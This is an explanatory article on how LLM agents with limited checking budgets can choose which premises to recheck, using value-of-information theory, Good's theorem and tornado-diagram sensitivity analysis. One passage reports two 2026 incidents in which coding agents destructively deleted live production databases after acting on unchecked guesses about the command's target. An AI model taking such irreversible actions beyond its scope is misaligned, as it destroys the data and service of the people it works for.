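# Which beliefs should an autonomous agent recheck? Value of information, sensitivity analysis and the judgement of LLM agents

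## The choice of what to recheck, with an example

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An LLM agent is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that takes actions through tools over many steps. The tools might be a search engine, a command line or a company's booking system. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that such an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) calls the software around the model the "harness". It runs the loop, passes commands to the tools and keeps a memory between sessions.

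A belief here is a statement that an agent treats as true when it picks an action, for example that a file is in a certain folder or that a customer still lives at a certain address. The word implies nothing about an inner life. Some beliefs come from memory, instructions or tool output, and others are guesses. A premise of an action is a belief that must be true for the action to turn out as intended.

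Before it acts, the agent can test a premise by querying the database, opening the file or asking the person in charge. Each of these is a check, an action that gathers fresh evidence about a belief but takes time, money or someone's attention. The agent's verification budget is the total amount of these resources it may spend on checks before or while it acts. That budget is almost never enough to check every premise, so the agent has to choose which ones to check.

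### Why an agent cannot check everything

One obstacle is that nobody can list every premise. To cross a river in a rowboat, a person needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. However long the list grows, someone will think of another condition. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. Because of it, even an agent with an unlimited budget would leave some premises untested.

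The other obstacle is that rechecking takes time away from the task. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) measured this in *ERRAND* with a small open model, Qwen3-8B, which made deliveries for 2,000 steps in a simulated world of sites, paths and flags. The agent started with a briefing of 26 true items, but then paths closed and prices changed without notice. With no limit on checking, an agent that rechecked eagerly spent 70.7% of its steps on checks. It finished 4.5 percentage points behind an agent that had a cap on checking and rechecked only when the expected benefit per step was high enough. Never rechecking was worse than either. An agent that trusted its briefing succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on items that were still true, and on 6.3% of the steps that relied on items that had changed.

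Experimenters limit verification in different ways. Wu and colleagues cap the number of checking actions per hundred steps. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) gives an agent six one-line memories and lets it look up the source records behind two of them. In the planning tasks of *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the agent must question a person who will send at most 15 messages. This last limit is closer to office work, where an agent is often constrained by how many questions a colleague is willing to answer.

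### Three ways a belief goes wrong

A belief can be false from the start because the agent guessed or relied on a record that was never right. It can be a misreading, where the agent drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. Or it can be stale, meaning that it was true when the agent recorded it but no longer is.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has an example of each in its catalogue of agent failures. An agent that writes database queries assumes that every table has a column named "created_at", and keeps inventing similar names. Another agent runs a command that fails for lack of permission, misses the error message, and carries on as though the command had worked. A third agent relies on an old snapshot of a database's structure to write queries, although the columns have since been renamed.

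How common each kind is depends a good deal on how one counts. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists 764 traces (records of a run) with an unsupported assumption or a guess, and only 14 in which an agent misread a tool's output. The 14 is probably too low a count of misreading, because the study also lists 715 traces in which agents either failed to find the evidence or attached it to the wrong person, step or question, and attaching evidence wrongly is a kind of misreading. *FAMA* (2026), a study of agents built on open models, treats extracting wrong values from long, untidy tool outputs as a separate failure type, since the right value was in the output.

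Stale beliefs have drawn the most attention. In *STT-Arena* (2026), where the surroundings change in the middle of a task, one of the main failures is continuing with the old plan and repeating nearly the same tool calls without checking the new state. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which later evidence invalidates something the model had learned about a user. The best model tested in the spring of 2026 answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. The newer evidence was already in the model's context, so there was nothing left to look up.

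The right check depends on the kind of error. An agent can catch a misreading by rereading the output, which often takes very little effort. Rereading won't reveal that a belief has gone stale, so for that the agent has to look at the world again. The age of a record is useful for spotting stale beliefs, but it doesn't help with a guess the agent made a minute ago.

Two accidents in 2026 show what can happen when a premise goes untested. In April a coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and the backups of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent had been working in a staging environment, a test copy where mistakes are harmless, and tried to solve a login problem by deleting a storage volume. The volume also belonged to the live system. Tom's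 Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". A language model's later account of its motives is weak evidence of them, but the premise was certainly false. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that the firm later recovered its data.

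The July case involved two bad premises. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells it from a developer's post on Reddit. Claude Opus 5 gave a database tool the address of the live database in the place meant for a scratch copy, which the tool empties before use. The tool then rebuilt the structure from an outdated folder. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two were not recreated because the folder didn't include them. The developer restored most of the data from backups and other sources.

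In both cases, checking the command's target would have been enough. That is easy to see afterwards, but the agent has to pick out the dangerous premise beforehand, from among many sound ones.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Two ideas from probability theory help with the choice. A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or a percentage, that measures how likely a statement is to be true. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. For example, a bet that pays 10 with probability 30% and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 3.

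*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that separates the relevant quantities. An agent has in memory a shipping address that the user supplied sixty days ago. Nothing contradicts the address, and its recorded confidence is 0.72. The agent is about to send either routine printed documents or a valuable item there.

If we take the recorded confidence at face value, the belief has a 28% chance of being false for either parcel, but the loss if it is false differs greatly. Suppose that lost documents cost 10 to print and send again, while the valuable item costs 2,000 to replace. The expected loss from a wrong address is then 2.8 for the documents and 560 for the valuable item. If a message to the customer costs 5 in staff time and delay, asking looks worthwhile for the valuable item but not for the documents.

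Whether the check is worth its cost depends on the remaining quantity, the check's power to change the action. Suppose the agent asks the customer to confirm the address but will send the valuable item to the stored address tonight whatever the reply. There is a 28% chance that the reply reveals a wrong address, which raises the expected loss to 2,000, and a 72% chance that it confirms the address, which lowers the expected loss to 0. The average is 560, the same as before the agent spent 5 on the message. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, evidence does not lower the average loss of an action that stays fixed. All the gain comes from cases in which the reply would lead the agent to do something else, such as hold the parcel back.

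The decision-relevance of a belief is whether learning the truth about it could change the best action, and how much would be gained by the change. A fact can affect a large amount of money without being decision-relevant. In the benchmark of Tang and colleagues, an agent must choose the most profitable blend of ingredients for a candy factory, and some of the prices in its records are wrong. The best possible profit appears to be $3,250 with the recorded price of glucose syrup, but it is $2,800 with the true price. The best blend is the same at either price, so asking about glucose syrup lowers the agent's profit estimate by $450 without changing what it should make. Correcting the price of maltose, another ingredient, does change the best blend.

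Wang and colleagues point out that one query may settle several premises, while other premises cannot be checked. Some checks are also unreliable.

### Tonight's migration

Suppose an agent looks after a company's customer database. Tonight it can migrate the database to a new system or wait. In whatever unit the company uses to measure value, waiting is worth 0 and migrating is worth 200 if four assumptions hold.

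| Assumption | How it may fail | Effect on the value of migrating | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Last night's backup is complete | 5% chance that it is false | −1,000 | −50 |
| (b) No weekly report is running | 20% chance that it is false | −300 | −60 |
| (c) The log path is right | 50% chance that it is false | −4 | −2 |
| (d) The estimated speed gain is right | The true gain is equally likely to be higher or lower | +80 or −80 | 0 |

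The migration writes a record of its progress to the log path. If the path is wrong, somebody has to find the file, so the loss is only 4. The speed gain is the benefit the company expects from the new system, and its estimated value is already included in the 200. The four assumptions are independent, so learning whether one is true gives no information about the others. Their effects add up, so if the backup is incomplete and a report is running, the company loses 1,300.

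The expected value of migrating is therefore

200 − (0.05 × 1,000) − (0.20 × 300) − (0.50 × 4) + (0.50 × 80 − 0.50 × 80) = 200 − 50 − 60 − 2 + 0 = 88.

Since 88 is more than 0, an agent that checks nothing migrates.

Migrating is the right choice on these numbers, but it is risky. The probability that the backup and the report are both in order is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, and in that case migrating is better than waiting regardless of the log path and the speed gain. In the remaining 24% of cases, at least one of the backup and the report is not in order, and migrating is always worse than waiting.

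Suppose that the agent can make only one check before it decides, and that all four checks cost the same and reveal the truth for certain. Which assumption should it check? There is a reason to choose each one. Being wrong about the backup would cause by far the largest loss. The running report has the largest expected loss, 60 against the backup's 50. The log path is the assumption most likely to be false. The speed gain is as uncertain as a coin toss, and much more money depends on it.

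### Five views, four disagreements

Five methods for choosing what to recheck are in use, and they would not all select the same beliefs. In decision theory, the agent rechecks by expected value of information, which is the average gain from choosing after a check instead of before it. Engineers and business planners often use sensitivity analysis to find the assumption that changes the outcome most when it alone varies. Another method is to check whatever the agent knows least about, which in the migration would be the log path or the speed gain. People who maintain stored data often consider how fast the world changes and recheck the beliefs most likely to be out of date. For dangerous actions, there is also the fixed rule, familiar from safety checklists, of verifying every listed premise before going ahead, whatever the estimates are.

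The disagreement between these views depends on four questions. Can an agent estimate the value of each check separately, and is the calculation worth the effort? Can a language model supply the probabilities and losses, which were assumed in the migration example? Can LLM agents tell which missing facts would change a decision, well enough for users to let them ask or check selectively? And what do LLM agents actually check when they can make only one or two checks?

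## Recheck by expected value of information

Decision analysts judge a check by its expected value of information, which is the average gain from choosing after the check instead of before it. They then subtract the cost of the check.

*The value of perfect information for the problem* (Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano, 2024) credits Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer with defining the expected value of perfect information in 1961, as the price of an answer that is certain to be true. Ronald Howard's paper "Information Value Theory" (1966) introduced the word "clairvoyance" for such answers. A company preparing a bid, for example, might ask what it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid. The figure is useful as an upper limit, because no real check of the same belief can be worth more.

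### Knowing everything

A state is one complete description of how the uncertain assumptions turn out. In the migration example, one state is "backup complete, report running, log path wrong, speed gain high". P(s) is the probability of state s, and v(a, s) is the value of action a in that state. Σₛ means a sum over all states, and maxₐ means the largest value over all available actions.

An agent that chooses now has to pick one action for all the states together, so the best it can do is

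value of choosing now = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) v(a, s).

An agent that learns the state first can pick the best action for each state separately:

value of choosing with perfect information = Σₛ P(s) maxₐ v(a, s).

*Expected value of information*, a page in the manual for the modelling program Analytica, defines the expected value of perfect information as the mean of the maximum minus the maximum of the mean.

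For the migration, choosing now has an expected value of 88. With full knowledge, the agent would migrate only when the backup and the report are both in order, which has a probability of 76%. Migrating in those states is worth 200 − 2 + 0 = 198 on average, where the 2 is the expected loss from the log path. Otherwise the agent would wait and get 0.

0.76 × 198 + 0.24 × 0 = 150.48

150.48 − 88 = 62.48

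Adding up the losses that knowledge would prevent gives the same figure. An agent that migrates without checking loses 802 on average when only the backup is bad (4% of cases), 102 when only the report is running (19%), and 1,102 when both have gone wrong (1%). Weighted by probability, these losses total 0.04 × 802 + 0.19 × 102 + 0.01 × 1,102 = 62.48. The agent should therefore plan to spend at most 62.48 on checks for this decision, whatever the checks are.

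That ceiling can be too high, because some of the uncertainty may be impossible to remove by checking. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, give the example of a levee. Engineers can study how strong it is, but they cannot find out in advance the highest water level of the coming decades. Straub and colleagues recommend averaging over such randomness first and valuing only the knowledge that somebody could obtain. The true speed gain might be like the water level, if nobody can measure it before the migration.

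### Knowing one assumption

Now suppose the clairvoyant answers only one question, about an assumption X. The other assumptions stay uncertain, so for each answer x the agent compares averages over everything it still doesn't know:

value of knowing X = Σₓ P(x) maxₐ E[v(a) | x] − maxₐ E[v(a)].

E[v(a)] is the expected value of action a, and E[v(a) | x] is its expected value once the agent knows x. Analysts call the result the expected value of partial perfect information.

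For example, if the agent learns that the backup is complete, the expected loss of 50 disappears and migrating is worth 200 − 60 − 2 = 138. If it learns that the backup is incomplete, migrating is worth 138 − 1,000 = −862, so the agent waits. The same calculation applies to the other three assumptions.

| Assumption | Value of migrating after good news | Value of migrating after bad news | Value of choosing after the check | Value of the check |
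|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Backup is complete | 138 | −862, so wait | 0.95 × 138 + 0.05 × 0 = 131.1 | 43.1 |
| (b) No report is running | 148 | −152, so wait | 0.80 × 148 + 0.20 × 0 = 118.4 | 30.4 |
| (c) Log path is right | 90 | 86, so migrate | 0.50 × 90 + 0.50 × 86 = 88 | 0 |
| (d) Speed gain | 168 if higher | 8 if lower, so migrate | 0.50 × 168 + 0.50 × 8 = 88 | 0 |

On this view, an agent with one check should use it on the backup. The log path is the assumption most likely to be false, and the speed gain is equally likely to be high or low, a difference of 160 units. But checking either is worth nothing, because the agent would migrate whatever the result. The speed gain comes close to being worth checking. If the migration had been worth 190 instead of 200, a low speed gain would have made it worth −2, and the agent would have waited. Even then, the check would have been worth only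 0.50 × 2 = 1.

A shortcut gives the same numbers. When the agent's current plan is to migrate, the value of a perfect check is the probability of bad news times the loss the agent then avoids. The check is worth 0.05 × 862 = 43.1 for the backup and 0.20 × 152 = 30.4 for the report. The original table ranks the report higher, with an expected effect of 60 compared with 50 for the backup, because those figures leave out what the migration would otherwise have earned.

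Straub and colleagues like the measure because its units are useful to a decision-maker. Telling a client that removing the uncertainty about some factor is worth 5,000 euros is more helpful than saying that the factor ranks third. Their motivating case is the choice among three Swiss sites for a nuclear waste repository. Some geological unknowns strongly affect the chance that erosion will expose the waste within a million years, but the same site would rank first whatever their values. Further study should go to the unknowns that have a smaller effect but might change the choice of site.

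Another of their examples shows that an assumption about a rejected option can be worth checking. An owner must buy one of three protection systems, which cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros. With expected damage added, the totals are 18.31, 15.84 and 17.12 million, so the owner picks the second system. The strength of the cheapest system does not affect the result of that choice. But if tests showed that it was about as strong as the second system, its total would fall to roughly 14 million and the owner would switch. An agent that rechecks only the premises of the action it favours will miss cases like this one.

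### A check that can be wrong

Most real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose the agent can run a quick test that flags 80% of incomplete backups but also 10% of complete ones. Textbooks call the value of such a check the expected value of sample information, because a statistical sample is the standard example of imperfect evidence.

The agent has to work out how likely each result is, and what it should believe afterwards.

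P(alarm) = 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.04 + 0.095 = 0.135

P(incomplete, given an alarm) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 29.6%

P(incomplete, given no alarm) = 0.01 / 0.865 ≈ 1.16%

After an alarm, migrating is worth about 138 − 296.3 = −158.3, so the agent waits. With no alarm, it is worth about 138 − 11.56 = 126.44, so the agent migrates.

0.865 × 126.44 + 0.135 × 0 ≈ 109.37

109.37 − 88 = 21.37

The quick test is worth about 21.4, half as much as a perfect check. It loses 0.01 × 862 = 8.62 through the bad backups it misses, and 0.095 × 138 = 13.11 through false alarms that stop a sound migration. False alarms therefore lose more value than misses, even though a miss can lead to a lost database. If the false-alarm rate rose above about 26% and nothing else changed, an alarm would be such weak evidence that the agent should migrate anyway. The test would then be worth nothing, although it would still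 detect 80% of the bad backups.

In general, for a check with possible results e,

value of choosing after the check = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) v(a, s),

where P(s | e) is the probability of state s once the agent has seen result e. A perfect check is the special case in which each result leaves no doubt about the assumption in question.

### Why free information never lowers expected value

In the parcel example, asking for the customer's address did nothing for an agent that would send the parcel to the stored address anyway. The general proof is short. Take any fixed action a and average its value over all the results that a check might give. By the rules of probability, P(e) × P(s | e) is the same as P(s) × P(e | s), so

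Σₑ P(e) Σₛ P(s | e) v(a, s) = Σₛ P(s) v(a, s) Σₑ P(e | s) = Σₛ P(s) v(a, s).

The last step holds because some result must occur in every state, so for each state s the probabilities P(e | s) add up to 1. A fixed action therefore has the same average value and the same average loss with or without the check. In the quick backup test, for example, an agent that migrates regardless of the alarm gets 126.44 with probability 0.865 and −158.3 with probability 0.135, which averages to the original 88.

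I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a free check never lowers the expected value of the agent's choice. Let a* be the action the agent would choose now. After each possible result, the agent can still choose a*, so the best action at that point is at least as good as a*. Averaged over the results, the value of choosing after the check is therefore at least the average value of a*, which equals the value of choosing now by the fixed-action result. The check raises the expected value if some result that could occur would make another action strictly better than a*, and all of the gain comes from such results.

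In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain the theorem with a tax analogy. A government that wants the highest total income can impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that works best there. The tailored scheme does at least as well as the single regime in every state, and therefore overall. The states correspond to the check's possible results, and the tax regimes correspond to actions.

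The theorem also explains why an imperfect check cannot be worth more than a perfect one. An agent that learns both the true condition of the backup and the result of the quick test does at least as well as an agent that learns only the test result. The test adds nothing to what the first agent knows about the backup, so that agent would do just as well with the true condition alone.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide than one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier answers. Frank Ramsey proved a version in a note he never published, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage gave a proof in his 1954 book.

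The guarantee holds only on average. The quick test will sometimes raise a false alarm, and the agent will then skip a migration that would have gone well. The guarantee also applies only to free checks. As Ahmed and Salow stress, a free check takes no money or time and causes no missed opportunities, and almost no check an agent makes meets that condition.

### Which checks to pay for

When the cost of a check is in the same unit as the value of the decision, the agent should subtract it from the check's expected value. A perfect backup check that costs 10 has a net value of 33.1, and a perfect report check that costs 2 has a net value of 28.4. Each is worth making on its own, but an agent that can make only one should check the backup. If the backup check cost 50, it would not be worth making, even with 1,000 at stake.

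After each check, the agent has to recalculate. If the backup turns out to be complete, the value of checking the report falls from 30.4 to 0.20 × 102 = 20.4. If the backup is bad, the agent will wait, so the report no longer matters. *How to Measure Anything*, a summary of the business consultant Douglas Hubbard's book of that name, describes a similar procedure. The analyst computes the information values, measures a variable with a high value, and repeats both steps until no remaining variable is worth measuring.

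Often the agent's budget for checks is in another unit, such as minutes of a colleague's time, and must cover many decisions. It then makes sense to rank checks by value per unit of that budget. Suppose the backup check takes ten minutes and the report check takes two. The backup check is worth 4.31 per minute and the report check 15.2, so the agent should do the report check first and can use the minutes saved for another decision.

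Ranking checks by ratio works well when each check is small compared with the budget, but it can fail when a check takes up much of the budget. Suppose the agent has ten minutes in total and no other decision to spend them on. If it follows the ratio, it checks the report first and has eight minutes left, too few to check the backup. It gains 30.4, but checking the backup alone would have gained 43.1. With so few checks, the agent can easily compare every combination that fits the budget.

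### The numbers the method needs

These calculations require a list of actions, a probability for each assumption and a value for each outcome. Critics point out that real decision-makers seldom have them. In the migration example, a small difference in one probability changes which check the agent should make. If p is the probability that the backup is incomplete, and the agent would migrate if it checked nothing, the perfect backup check is worth 862p and the report check is worth 20.4 + 200p. The two are equal when p is about 3.1%, so an agent that puts the risk at 5% should check the backup, while one that puts it at 2% should check the report. Few people could say with confidence which of those estimates is more accurate.

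Misjudging p does little harm near the crossing point, where the two checks are worth about the same. At a p of 3%, the backup check is worth 25.9 and the report check 26.4, so choosing the wrong one loses about half a unit. A larger error does more harm. If the true p is 1%, the backup check is worth only 8.6 and the report check 22.4, so choosing the backup check loses 13.8 units.

Hubbard replies that people can learn to give usable probabilities. In *Explaining ‘How to Measure Anything’* (Analytics, 2014), Hubbard and Douglas Samuelson report on more than 900 people trained by Hubbard's firm. Before the training, people who called themselves 90% certain might be right less than 60% of the time. After about half a day, some 80% of the trainees were nearly perfectly calibrated, meaning they were right about as often as they expected to be. These are the firm's figures for its own course,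 and good calibration in an exercise may not carry over to an unfamiliar decision. But they do show that people can state a probability without recorded frequencies.

### Attitudes to risk

The calculations so far treat a loss of 1,000 as ten times as bad as a loss of 100, but many companies would regard it as worse than that. Decision theorists allow for this with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much it matters to the decision-maker. Good's theorem still holds with utilities in place of money, but the values of the checks change, sometimes by a lot.

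Suppose the company's utility for a result x is 1 − e^(−x/500), a standard formula for someone who dislikes risk. Here 500 is the risk tolerance, and a smaller number means more caution. Migrating without any checks then has a lower expected utility than waiting, so the agent waits by default. A perfect backup check is now valuable because it can make migrating acceptable. The most the company should pay for it is −500 × ln(0.95 × 0.794 + 0.05 × 1), or about 109, compared with 43.1 before. (The 0.794 is the average of e^(−x/500) for a migration with a complete backup, and the 1 is its value for waiting.) The most it should pay for the report check rises less, from 30.4 to about 42.

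*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites a 1981 result that there is no general relation between risk aversion and the value of information. It also warns that once risk matters, analysts can measure this value in more than one way. They can report the increase in expected utility or the buying price, which is the most one should pay for the information. The paper describes two departments that share an exponential utility function like the one above. One must decide whether to take an even bet of $1,000. The other must choose between a sure $1,000 and a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. For risk tolerances between about $2,200 and $4,850, information about the first bet gives the larger increase in utility, but information about the second has the higher buying price. An agent that shares one verification budget among many tasks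 should use the buying price, because it is in money and can be compared with the cost of each check.

Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano raise a different objection, about one-off decisions. In a classic problem they use, a company can drill for oil or sell its land for $90,000. Drilling has a 25% chance of a $700,000 profit and otherwise loses $100,000, so its expected value is $100,000. With perfect information, the company would drill if there was oil and sell if there wasn't, for an expected value of 0.25 × 700,000 + 0.75 × 90,000 = $242,500. The information is therefore worth $142,500. They argue that no sensible manager would pay that much for a survey, because drilling costs $100,000 and shows whether there is oil. They would cap the payment at $90,000, the most the company could get for dry land.

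The cap is hard to defend. A company that drills a dry hole ends up $190,000 worse off than if it had sold the land, because it loses the sale as well as the drilling cost. If it pays the full $142,500 for the survey and the land is dry, it sells and ends up $52,500 down. If it drills without a survey, as it otherwise would, it ends up $100,000 down in the same case. A manager who can't accept a loss of $52,500 is averse to risk, and that aversion belongs in the utility function. Once it is included, the best choice might well be to sell the land rather than drill.

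### When knowing more does harm

Philosophers have found cases in which one of the premises of Good's proof fails. Skyrms lists several of these premises in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that the check must not change the thing it tests. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello lights a match to check that it is dry, which uses it up. An agent that tested its backup by restoring it over the live database would make the same mistake.

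The agent must also be sure that it will learn correctly from the result and then choose the best action. An agent that sees the alarm and migrates anyway has wasted the check, and one that misreads the result may do worse than if it had never checked. This is a practical worry for LLM agents, since the models that Chao and colleagues tested often failed to use newer evidence already in their context.

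Ahmed and Salow describe a subtler failure. A person glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions, and can tell the direction only to within one step either way. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so the evidence favours "even" when the truth is "odd", and the reverse happens when the hand is at an even number. Someone who would bet on whether the number is odd or even should therefore refuse to look. The case requires that the viewer can't tell exactly what the evidence was. A viewer who knew that it was "52, 53 or 54" could work out that the hand was at 53. Whether perception is ever like this is disputed. An agent is less likely to face this problem when a tool returns a written result.

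Lara Buchak objects to expected utility itself. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she argued that looking for more evidence is not always rational, because evidence can mislead and the possible gains may not make up for that risk. Her decision theory gives extra weight to bad outcomes. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) sets out the calculation, which starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. This is ordinary expected utility when r(p) = p, while r(p) = p² gives improvements less weight and so makes the agent cautious.

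Ye works through a small example with r(p) = p² in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*. Three states have probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A safe bet pays 2, 1 and 0 in these states, and a bold bet pays −1, 4 and 0.

Safe bet: 0 + (1/2)² × 1 + (1/6)² × 1 ≈ 0.28

Bold bet: −1 + (5/6)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 4 ≈ 0.14

The agent prefers the safe bet. Now it can find out, for nothing, whether the third state is the true one. If it is, both bets pay 0. If it isn't, the remaining probabilities become 1/3 and 2/3, and the values become

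Safe bet: 1 + (1/3)² × 1 ≈ 1.11

Bold bet: −1 + (2/3)² × 5 ≈ 1.22.

The agent would then switch to the bold bet, so looking first amounts to taking that bet. The agent now rates the bold bet at 0.14, so it refuses free information to keep the 0.28.

Ye replies that the trouble comes from the switching. An agent that can settle on a plan beforehand and keep to it loses nothing by looking, because "take the safe bet whatever I learn" is one of the plans it can choose. Campbell-Moore and Salow accept that the principle holds for such an agent, but they call this defence somewhat trivial. The defence suits software, because designers can write the plan down before the check runs. For those who see no reason to depart from expected utility, the example counts against Buchak's theory. On ordinary expected value, the bold bet is better from the start, at 1.17 against 0.67, and the check does no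 harm.

Skyrms finds another exception in evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects the chooser to take that box alone and leave a second box that visibly holds $1,000. A follower of the theory would refuse a free look into the closed box, because anyone who has looked will take both boxes, and taking both is evidence that the million is missing. Few of an agent's checks are like this one.

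Information more commonly does harm through other people's reactions to it. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) mentions games in which the player who moves second is worse off for seeing the first player's move. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If they choose their outputs without seeing each other's choice, each makes 4 units in equilibrium and earns 16. If the first firm knows that the second will see its output before choosing, it makes 6 units. The second firm's best response is to make 3, which earns it only 9. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, found that almost every pattern is possible in games. Information can help both players, help only the player who receives it, help only the other player, or hurt both.

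Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, replied that such examples compare two different games. When one larger game contains both situations, a player does not end up worse off by becoming better informed if no one else's information changes. In the example, the second firm loses nothing by looking if its rival believes it can't look, because the rival still makes 4 units. The harm comes from the rival knowing about the look. A backup or a log path doesn't react to being checked, so most of an agent's checks avoid this problem. An agent that negotiates is more exposed, because asking a supplier about a delivery date may reveal how urgent the order is.

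### What organisations measure

Hubbard argues that organisations do roughly the opposite of what the method recommends, a pattern he calls the measurement inversion. By 1999 he had analysed about 20 large investments in information technology, each with 40 to 80 uncertain variables, and had computed an information value for every variable. The great majority of these values were zero. The variables with high values were routinely ones that the client had never measured, and clients spent most of their measuring time on variables with little or no information value. In mezhermnt's *INTERVIEW TRANSCRIPT* he reports the same pattern from 55 such studies over twelve years. Hubbard and Samuelson report that by 2014 Hubbard's firm had carried out more than 80 major analyses, in fields from pharmaceuticals to military logistics, with consistent results.

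The zeros are believable, since two of the four assumptions in the migration example also have a value of zero because they cannot change the choice. The evidence for the claim about clients' habits is weaker. It comes from a consultant who sells the remedy, and his clients are organisations that had found a decision hard enough to pay for help. Timing may also explain part of the pattern. A company that has tracked its system downtime for years knows it well, so one more measurement adds little, even if the earlier ones were worth making.

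Habit probably explains some of it too. Hubbard's chapter *Quantifying the Value of Information* quotes the management writer Charles Handy on the "McNamara fallacy", in which people measure what is easy to measure and end up treating the rest as unimportant. An LLM agent could make the same mistake, because it can reread a file in a second but may need an hour to find out whether the finance team is running a report.

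## Recheck by sensitivity: tornado diagrams and thresholds

An agent that can't put a probability on each assumption may still be able to work out how much the outcome would change if an assumption turned out differently. Sensitivity analysis measures that change, and on this view the agent should recheck the assumptions that affect the outcome most.

Its main attraction is that it requires so little. Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues (2018) note in *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis* that the simple versions need only a range of possible values for each input. Someone who doesn't know whether the backup has a 2% or a 5% chance of being incomplete can usually still say what happens if it is. The analyst doesn't need a list of rival actions either. Borgonovo and colleagues mention institutions that have already chosen an action and want to know which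 factors to monitor while they carry it out.

The results are also easy to read. O'Reilly's *Figuring Out What Is Important* recommends a sensitivity chart for teams that disagree about their estimates, because a dispute over an input near the bottom of the chart is not worth more time. SmartOrg's *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) reports from consulting experience that the top three or four inputs typically capture 80 to 90% of the effects of uncertainty, even in complex models.

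### How to draw a tornado diagram

The usual chart is the tornado diagram, which has one horizontal bar for each assumption. To draw it, the analyst needs a model that calculates a single result, such as profit, from the assumptions. SmartOrg's procedure starts from a base case, in which each assumption is ideally set to its median. Each assumption also gets a low value, with a 10% chance that the truth is lower, and a high value, with a 10% chance that it is higher.

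The analyst then runs the model twice for each input, once at its low value and once at its high value, while holding the other inputs at their base values. Each bar covers the range of results for one input. The bars run from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, so the chart is shaped like a funnel.

SmartOrg's worked case is a medical equipment firm that may develop a new instrument, worth $27 million in the base case. Of the 19 inputs, the instrument's peak market share has the longest bar, and the technical success of the design has the next longest. Together they account for 87% of the total when the analyst squares the length of every bar and adds up the squares. (For independent inputs, squared lengths are roughly proportional to each input's contribution to the overall uncertainty.)

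When inputs tend to move together, the analyst varies them as a group, because each can have a short bar even if their joint effect is large. For example, pressure on medical spending would push down the prices of all the firm's products at once, so the analyst varies those prices together.

### The migration as a tornado

In the migration example, the base case is that all four assumptions hold, which makes migrating worth 200. Waiting is worth 0, so the chart needs a vertical line at 0 to mark where the best action changes.

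| Assumption | Bar over the full range | Bar from 10th to 90th percentile | Crosses 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Backup is complete | −800 to 200 | No bar | Only over the full range |
| (b) No report is running | −100 to 200 | −100 to 200 | Yes |
| (d) Speed gain | 120 to 280 | 120 to 280 | No |
| (c) Log path is right | 196 to 200 | 196 to 200 | No |

Over the full ranges, the backup has by far the longest bar. An agent that can make only one check would use it on the backup, which is also the best choice by expected value of information.

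The speed gain's bar is 160 units long, forty times the length of the log path's, but checking the speed gain is worth nothing because the whole bar lies above 0. A bar's length measures how much a belief can affect the outcome, but the belief can change the choice only if its bar crosses 0.

The convention of drawing each bar from the 10th to the 90th percentile is more misleading. The backup has only a 5% chance of being incomplete, so it is complete at both percentiles and its bar has zero length. The report moves to the top, and the agent drops the most valuable check it could make.

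Textbooks avoid this by treating yes-or-no inputs separately. In O'Reilly's *How to Develop a Tornado Graph*, the analyst switches them between success and failure regardless of the odds, and SmartOrg does the same with technical success. This restores the backup's bar, but only if someone has described the backup as a yes-or-no input. If an agent instead recorded the percentage of customer records saved, the 10th percentile would be 100%, and the backup would again have no bar.

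The exemption also means that the bar's length no longer depends on probability. The bar would be 1,000 units long even if the chance of an incomplete backup were one in a million. At a chance of 1%, the report is already the better thing to check, but the backup is still at the top of the tornado diagram.

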